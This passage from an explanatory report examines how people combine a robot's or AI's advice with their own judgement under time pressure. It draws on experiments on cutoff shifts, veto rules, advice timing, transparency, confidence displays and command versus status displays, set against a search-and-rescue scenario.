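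Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a similar problem in a contest to forecast which of 30 Kickstarter ventures would raise more money. The best AI model put nearly four in five pairs in the right order, and the best people about three in five. Combining human forecasts with the AI's gave less accurate results than using the AI's alone. An ideally weighted combination would have done no worse than the AI, since it could have given the human forecasts zero weight, but the researchers would have needed to know the ideal weights beforehand.

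Under a third rule, the more confident party decides. The searcher then has to choose a corridor and rate her confidence before the deadline, or the team follows the robot's choice by default. The team also needs a way to break ties in confidence, which are common if both use a short rating scale.

### When silence counts as consent

The robot can also act on its own choice unless the searcher vetoes it in time. For example, it might announce at each fork that it will lead her into its preferred corridor in five seconds, and if she vetoes that, they take the other one.

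As before, the searcher hears clear knocking at half the forks and should overrule the robot only when that knocking contradicts it. If she always had time to overrule it, the two would take the correct corridor at 82.5% of forks, compared with 80% for the robot alone.

Now suppose she can decide within five seconds at only 60 of every 100 forks, with the same mix of clear and unclear knocking. At the other 40 she stays silent and the robot goes ahead. They take the right corridor at 60 × 0.825 + 40 × 0.80 = 81.5 forks in 100. If the robot had to wait for her approval instead, it would still be waiting at 40 of the forks when the five seconds ran out, and they would enter the right corridor in time at only 49.5.

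The robot alone would have been right at 80 forks, so her vetoes add only 1.5 correct choices. A ten-second window might let her decide at 90 forks and raise the total to about 82.3. But the robot would have to wait longer at nearly every fork, and the gain would disappear if the extra five seconds cut the trapped person's chance of survival by about 1%.

Whether silence should count as consent depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the robot is right 80% of the time, going ahead without the searcher's answer is better than standing still only when a wrong turn does less than four times as much harm as a right turn does good. Silence is also ambiguous, because the searcher may agree with the robot or may not have heard it. An experimenter who counted every silence as acceptance would overestimate how much searchers rely on the robot.

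### How much should advice shift a person's cutoff?

When the person has the final word, joint accuracy depends on how she uses the advice. In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent cutoff model for aids that answer only yes or no. It represents the searcher's evidence as a point on a scale, here from strong evidence for corridor A to strong evidence for corridor B. She chooses B if the point lies above her cutoff. She lowers the cutoff when the robot recommends B, so she accepts weaker evidence for B, and raises it when the robot recommends A.

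*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the best position for the cutoff as

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′,

where p is the probability that B is right given the robot's advice, and d′ is the searcher's own sensitivity. The result is the distance from the middle of the scale, in standard deviations. Her average accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d′ of 1.05. If a robot that is right 80% of the time recommends B, her cutoff should move to ln(0.2/0.8)/1.05, or −1.32. If it recommends A, the cutoff should move to +1.32.

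With these shifts she is right 82% of the time. If she moves her cutoff only half as far, she is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than if she always followed the robot.

The weaker her own evidence, the further she should move the cutoff. If haste cuts her accuracy to 60%, the ideal shift roughly doubles, to 2.74. If she still moves her cutoff by only 0.66, she is right 72% of the time, 8 percentage points less than the robot alone. A hurried person can therefore lose much more accuracy by relying on the robot only as much as she did before.

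### Real shifts are too small

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's behaviour with this model and several other models in three experiments with 113 people in total. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, which was difficult because the colours were split about 52 to 48. In some blocks of trials, they first saw the answer of an on-screen aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. They got feedback after every answer and had no deadline.

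Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better to copy the aid every time. The ideal cutoff shift was 1.19 standard deviations. Participants' shifts averaged 0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, about half the ideal.

The researchers also calculated how sensitive each participant would have been under seven rules for combining the two judgements. The last column shows the average gap between each rule's prediction and participants' actual sensitivity.

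| Rule | How it produces a final choice | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | Combines graded evidence, giving the more sensitive party more weight | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Combines graded evidence, giving both parties the same weight | +0.92 |
| Ideal cutoff shift | Moves the person's cutoff by the best amount | +0.69 |
| Either says orange | Answers "blue" only if both do | +0.46 |
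| Better party decides | Always uses the more sensitive party's answer | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in a random 93% of cases, matching its reliability | +0.11 |
| Coin toss | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest to participants' actual performance, and designers could use it to predict roughly how well people will do. But participants can't have been using it, because it would have made them agree with the aid much more often than they did.

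Two explanations fitted the detailed data almost equally well. People may shift their cutoffs too little, or each person may defer to the aid in a random share of cases, anywhere from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because they think people probably have some common tendency.

People can differ that much, however. By the last quarter of Schuler and Yang's drone task, which had ten-second trials, 16 of the 41 participants followed more than 90% of alarms without checking, and 15 did so for fewer than 10%. This only partly supports the idea of random deference, because the second group may have been checking the alarms rather than ignoring them.

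A better test is whether people keep their own answer when their evidence is strong, as they would if they were shifting their cutoff but not if they were deferring at random. Holbrook's participants mostly gave up answers they were less sure of, which fits a shifting cutoff. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) found that a mixture fitted best, with people shifting their cutoffs in some trials and deferring outright in others.

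More detailed advice didn't make people use the aid efficiently. In the two Bartlett and McCarley experiments where the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, it raised people's d′ by 0.48 and 0.58, compared with 0.55 in the experiment without ratings. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* describes attempts to present the aid's judgement in other ways, including likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, but people still used it inefficiently.

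Better aids also don't make people use them more efficiently. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people came close to the best possible performance with an aid that was right 60% of the time, because they rightly gave it little weight. They fell far short with aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time. *Leaving money on the table*, a study of 127 people, attributes such losses to people failing to rely more on an aid when it is better or when their own task is harder. Time pressure makes the searcher's task harder, so she would need to rely more on the aid. These losses may be larger outside simple laboratory tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people used an aid even less efficiently than in earlier, more abstract experiments.

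### Letting the surer party decide

If people are poor at choosing which advice to follow, they might do better with a fixed rule. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, tested the rule of using the answer of whichever party, human or AI, was more confident. A hundred people drove pairs of simulated robots through a narrow doorway and judged which robot had the shorter control delay. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw an on-screen AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The driving had a time limit, but the researchers describe none for the judgement.

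The researchers analysed 80 participants after excluding people who were right less than 65% of the time or gave almost every answer the same confidence rating. They adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time, and set the AI's accuracy at 70% too. The AI's confidence ratings came from people who had done the task earlier. For 42 participants, the AI was usually more confident when it was right, while for the other 38, its confidence had little relation to whether it was right. The researchers call these AIs well and poorly calibrated, but they measured only whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, not whether it matched the AI's accuracy.

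When the AI's confidence was informative, people who changed their answers corrected a mistake about four times as often as they introduced one (42.5% to 11.0%). When it was uninformative, the two were almost equally common (28.4% to 25.6%). The researchers describe these figures as shares of all changes, but that can't be right. With only two robots to choose from, every change either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so each pair should add up to 100%.

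When a participant and the AI disagreed, the more confident of the two was right more often than the participant's final choice. Nguyen and colleagues report 64% versus 60% with the informative AI. They also report that taking the more confident party's answer was right 75% of the time with the informative AI and 70% with the uninformative one. These figures are consistent if the first pair covers only disagreements and the second covers all trials. If two parties are each right 70% of the time and err independently, both are right in 49% of trials and they disagree in 42%. A rule that is right in 64% of the disagreements is then right in about 76% of all trials.

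If that reading is correct, the rule beat either party alone by about 5 percentage points when the AI's confidence was informative, and gained almost nothing when it wasn't. Across all trials, it beat letting people decide by less than 2 points.

With the uninformative AI, the rule reportedly did slightly worse than the more accurate of the two parties. But the test statistic, 1.15, is much too small for the reported significance level, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

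The rule may work less well when one party is much better than the other. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, used a similar task without an AI and paired people's answers afterwards. The surer person's answer was right more often than the better person's alone, but the gain was smaller when their skills differed more. Accuracy within these pairs differed by at most 11 percentage points, and the gap between a searcher and a robot may be much larger.

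### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

A joint decision can beat the person alone without beating the machine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement on the better of the two "synergy". They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI. The new set has 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier one.

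Both analyses express differences in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the combination did better, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the 2024 analysis, the person and AI together beat both working alone by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

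In one set of experiments, people working with an AI beat the better of the two alone at identifying birds, but not at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. People couldn't have reached 90% by choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's, so they must have been good at choosing which advice to accept. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possibility is that people and the AI shared fewer errors on the birds.

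The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. Combinations fell short by 0.27 on tasks that required choosing between set options. On tasks that required creating something, they gained 0.19 on average, but with only 34 results this could be due to chance. GlobeNewswire's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that teams often did worse than the AI alone at tasks such as detecting deepfakes and diagnosing patients, but often beat both the human and the AI alone at tasks such as summarising social media posts. Choosing a corridor is a choice between set options, so it belongs with detecting deepfakes and diagnosing patients.

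"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because someone has to know beforehand which one is better. A searcher who is new to working with a robot doesn't know, and might sensibly use both opinions. The comparison is also slightly biased against the team, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured averages.

The 2026 analysis is a useful check on the first, but it is limited as evidence about robots. Only 171 of its results included the AI's performance alone. It also left out simple decision aids and machines with a hidden human operator, which many of the experiments on robot advice used. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the AI agents' work. In an exploratory analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. For example, a searcher could have the robot test whether the floor will hold while she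 listens for knocking.

These averages may also underestimate what people could achieve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people were told the right answers as they went. The combination averaged +0.12 relative to the better of the two alone with this feedback, and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the papers compared the same task with and without feedback.

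### Why keep the person in the decision?

If the robot is more accurate, a team that cares only about average accuracy might leave the decision to it. One reason to involve the searcher is that she may notice something the robot can't measure, such as a collapsed ceiling. But people don't always do better on unusual cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

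A second reason is that some mistakes are much worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very harmful errors, even if overall accuracy falls. Suppose the robot takes the wrong corridor at 20 forks in 100, and in two of those 20 corridors the floor is about to collapse. A searcher who reviews its choices stops it both times, but she also wrongly overrules it elsewhere, so together they make 22 ordinary mistakes. If a collapse does as much harm as ten ordinary mistakes, the total harm is equal to 38 ordinary mistakes (18 + 20) with the robot alone and 22 with the searcher.

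The searcher doesn't have to review every choice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied how to divide work between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, along with the AI's predictions. People gave these predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

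Such a policy would suit a searcher with little time, since she could concentrate on the forks where the robot's confidence was low. But she would not review any fork where the robot was confidently wrong. If the robot confidently mistook heat from a burning pipe for a survivor, she would not get the chance to object. The policy therefore depends on the robot being less confident in unfamiliar conditions.

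A third reason is that a rescue service may want a person to answer for choices that could kill someone, and the law may require it. But a person with the final word may not have time to use it. Salatino's cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible when they had an AI's advice or less time to decide. In the veto example, the searcher can't make up her mind at 40 forks in every 100, and the robot takes the wrong corridor at about eight of them. It would be unfair to blame her for those mistakes just because she had a veto.

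## What helps people use a robot's advice well when time is short?

A design can make a hurried person's choices more accurate or faster, but improving one often worsens the other. For example, a searcher who has to choose a corridor before she hears the robot's advice may copy fewer of its mistakes, but choosing first takes seconds she may not have. Researchers have tested several designs in screen-based experiments, but only a few compared people who had more time with people who had less.

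### Advice first or answer first?

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to sick aliens online. Each alien had symptoms and its own treatment rules, so every case was a small logic puzzle. The best medicine scored one point, an acceptable one scored half a point and the rest scored nothing. An on-screen AI recommended a medicine and gave a reason that people could check against the rules. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so someone who always copied it would have averaged 0.70 points per puzzle.

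One group worked without the AI. A second saw its advice together with the puzzle, and a third answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. A fourth group got a random mixture of the three arrangements. The time pressure came from a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, with 20 seconds for reconsidering a first answer, but people could overrun it without penalty.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with no timers. Overreliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their final answers.

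| Assistance | Timers | Score per puzzle | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | No | 0.73 | 76 | 50% |
| Mixture | Yes | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ reliably in score, speed or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered before seeing it and scored about the same, but they overrelied on it more.

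Hurried people made more mistakes even without the AI, so some of the rise from 41% to 59% may be coincidental agreement. But coincidence should also have affected the people who answered first, and their overreliance rose by only 8 percentage points.

The better arrangement depends on whether other cases are waiting. With timers, the averages work out to about 1.1 points a minute when people saw the AI's advice first, 0.8 when they answered first and 0.7 without the AI, which favours advice first for a doctor with a queue of patients. But points per minute is a poor measure when a wrong answer can kill, because someone who copied the AI within five seconds every time would have scored about eight. A searcher at a single fork needs the most accurate choice she can make before the deadline.

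An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers and found no reliable rise in overreliance when the advice came first. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working quickly without it, much as Rice's students kept following their aid. Removing a deadline may therefore not be enough to slow people down.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which stage of the decision is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Giving them less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, while giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. A robot that gives advice in the last two seconds may therefore have little influence, even when it is right.

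### Who needs slowing down?

Swaroop and colleagues also split people in half by how much they overrelied. Those who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely.

Overreliers and the other half of participants benefited from different arrangements. Among hurried people who got a mixture of the two arrangements, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same either way but were faster with the advice first. On easy puzzles, overreliers also scored about the same either way and saved time when the advice came first.

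Answering first probably helps overreliers because it makes them do the analysis they skip when they can see the aid's answer. People who already check the advice gain little from the extra step. An adaptive aid could therefore make overreliers answer first on hard problems and give everyone else its advice immediately.

The evidence for this rule is thin. About 46 people got the mixture with timers, so each half had only about 23. At their average speed, each person would have seen about four hard puzzles with each arrangement. The researchers found the pattern by exploring their data and did not test the rule on new people.

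The researchers have better evidence that some people use advice well under pressure. People who overrelied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it. That is partly true by definition, since the researchers chose them for rejecting bad advice. But it remained true when the researchers sorted people by how much they overrelied in the first ten minutes and scored them on the next ten.

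An adaptive aid might also change how people respond to its advice. When people had no timer, they overrelied more on advice shown with the puzzle if they got it only some of the time. This difference disappeared when they were timed, perhaps because hurried people already relied heavily on the AI.

### Advice only after a contradiction

An aid can also let people answer first and show its advice only if their answer differs from its own. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Each person judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with an AI's advice beside the photographs, and 40 with advice shown only after they gave an answer that differed from the AI's. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, and there was no deadline.

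Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, and they did not differ significantly overall. The reported percentages give these errors per 1,000 pairs:

| Error | Advice beside the photographs | Advice only after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

When the AI gave advice only after a person's answer contradicted its own, people rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice less often. But the AI gave no advice when it had made the same mistake as the person. Together with the wrong advice that people accepted, these cases make 28 errors shared with the AI, compared with 21 when the advice was always visible. Accuracy with advice after a contradiction was 93.2%, barely above the AI's 92.5%.

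An aid that gives advice only when it disagrees also seems less reliable than it is. The AI disagreed with people on about 154 of every 1,000 pairs and was right on 98 of those, or 64%. Someone who saw only these objections would not guess that the AI was right 92.5% of the time overall. People did tell right objections from wrong ones fairly well, accepting 59% of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones.

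This design could save time because the AI interrupts on only about one in six or seven pairs. But people must first judge every pair unaided, and Kokje and colleagues analysed accuracy and agreement, not speed. In another of their experiments, 80 people could choose when to ask for the advice. They asked for it on 27% of pairs and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it.

### Showing the reasons

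Seeing the reasons for advice might help people judge it faster. Tatasciore and Loft tested this with time limits of 25 and 12 seconds in their task of assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions. Showing more of the reasoning helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit.

Showing a robot's reasons for its advice can still help hurried people. For example, the reasons might raise accuracy from 80% to 85% when people have 25 seconds and from 70% to 75% when they have 12. Haste would lower accuracy by 10 percentage points with or without the reasons, but hurried people would still gain 5 points from seeing them.

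In a related experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles in 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds for each choice and help from an aid that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display gave reasons for the aid's advice, listing the conditions it had considered, such as rain, and their expected effects on each vehicle. This display made people more accurate and faster, perhaps because it did some of the calculation for them.

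Giving reasons for advice can also make people more willing to accept it. The same paper reports that the gains in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Accepting advice more readily helps when the aid is usually right, but it risks more errors when the aid is often wrong.

Letting operators choose how much detail to see did not help. In the two studies in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people could choose the fuller display for each mission. They chose it 41% of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Always showing the fuller display sped up decisions in these studies without improving accuracy. Across the researchers' pooled studies of this task, however, it improved both speed and accuracy.

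Reminders to be careful did no better. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose trust in the aid was inappropriate got a message telling them to take their time and check the display, but it did not make their use of the advice more accurate. Neither of these two papers compared different time limits, though a message to slow down would be hard to follow with 12 seconds left.

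### Showing the aid's confidence

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They used this information, but it didn't help overall. When the aid was less confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and took longer to decide.

When there are only two options, advice that a robot gives with low confidence can still be more likely right than wrong. Suppose a robot advises a searcher which way to go at each fork. It is highly confident at half the forks, where it is right 90% of the time, and less confident at the other half, where it is right 60% of the time. If the searcher always follows its advice, she is right 75% of the time. If she follows only the highly confident advice and does the opposite of the rest, she is right 65% of the time.

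*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on in-flight icing. Some pilots saw an aid's confidence in each case, while others knew only its overall reliability. The first group was less likely to follow the aid blindly, but many of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes right. A robot that reports low confidence should therefore make clear whether its advice is still better than a guess.

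### Bonuses, penalties and fluent explanations

Employers might encourage people to use advice more carefully by paying them for accuracy. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes an experiment in which 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. Everyone worked under three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for each right answer, the second also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer, and the third paid the 50 cents only for right answers given within 30 seconds.

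A third of the people saw only the AI's advice. Another third also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and the rest saw the advice with a short explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever answer the AI gave, so the explanations for wrong advice were as fluent as those for right advice.

The penalty made people slower without clearly making them more accurate. They took 40% longer over their first answers and 10% longer to consider the advice. But the paper also gives an average of about 30 seconds per review both with and without the penalty, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The penalty also made people who saw ChatGPT's explanations resist a smaller share of the wrong advice.

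The timed bonus worked worse. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, those offered this bonus corrected fewer of their mistakes when the advice was right and gave up more of their right answers when it was wrong. They seem to have become worse at choosing which advice to accept. Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, but greater reliance alone would also have led them to accept more of its right advice.

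When given a 30-second limit, people took only 20 seconds on average. They may have been leaving a safety margin, but a visible countdown can apparently make people hurry more than they need to.

These results may not apply to a more accurate adviser. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time, and people working alone did little better than chance. Each person judged only eight reviews under each scheme, so the measures of good and bad switching are each based on about two cases per person. The paper reports that ChatGPT's explanations improved accuracy, but its appendix lists identical accuracy figures for all three groups, so the size of any gain is unclear.

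### Describe the problem or command an action?

A robot can tell a searcher what it has detected or tell her what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested both kinds of support on 27 pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, 16 of them with ice on the wings or the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had neither.

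Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with none, especially with the command display or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A wrong command is dangerous because recovery from a stalled tailplane is largely the opposite of recovery from a stalled wing.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that pilots stalled 30% of the time without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. The information was accurate 70% of the time. If these rates apply equally to all the approaches with ice, pilots with a display would have stalled about 39% of the time, more often than those without one. The information would have had to be accurate about 83% of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. The 89% figure may be based on very few approaches,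 since it matches eight out of nine.

Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, when an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one. This exception is plausible because a pilot who sees only where the ice is must still work out what to do. But the experiment did not compare longer and shorter deadlines, so we can't tell from it how short the time must be before a command is the better choice.

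### From a screen to a robot

None of these experiments used a robot. A screen can show advice and its reasons together, and people can look back at them. A spoken sentence, such as "There is body heat in the right-hand corridor, and I am 80% sure", takes up time the searcher needs for listening.

Pointing is quicker and leaves her free to listen, but like a command display, it gives an action without a reason. A reasonable compromise would be to point at once and add two words, such as "body heat". If she can see a hot pipe in that corridor, she then has grounds to ignore the robot. The robot could also signal by touch. Bragg and colleagues describe a simulator study with 24 pilots in which vibrations showed promise for conveying information about icing. A wristband could similarly signal left or right, though the searcher might miss the vibration while crawling over rubble.

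Having her answer before getting the robot's advice may be impractical at a fork. In the alien task, this took 14 seconds longer than giving the advice first, and she has only ten seconds in total. The extra time might be shorter in a simpler task, but it may still be too long.

Having the robot speak only when it disagrees with the searcher is easier to adapt, because the robot could treat her first steps into a corridor as her answer. In the earlier example, the searcher was right at 70% of forks and the robot at 80%, and they disagreed at 38 in 100. The robot would save the time spent talking at the other 62, but she would hear each objection only after she had started walking. She would also need a sign that the robot was working, such as a steady light, so that she didn't mistake a broken robot's silence for agreement.

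Adapting to overreliers would take preparation. Swaroop and colleagues could identify them because they knew when the AI was wrong, but a robot on a real mission lacks that information about its own recommendations. A rescue team could instead identify overreliers beforehand, using drills with known answers and planned errors. In the alien task, a person who worked with timers and saw the advice first would have met about six faulty recommendations in ten minutes. A drill with a robot that is right 80% of the time would need about 30 forks to include six.

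A robot's body may also change how well these designs work. In the virtual fire, more people followed a humanlike robot towards danger than a less humanlike one. If a robot already has that much influence, giving reasons could make people even more likely to follow its bad advice. Researchers could test this by having the same robot point, describe what it has detected, or do both. They could give people either ten or thirty seconds and make some of the robot's advice wrong.
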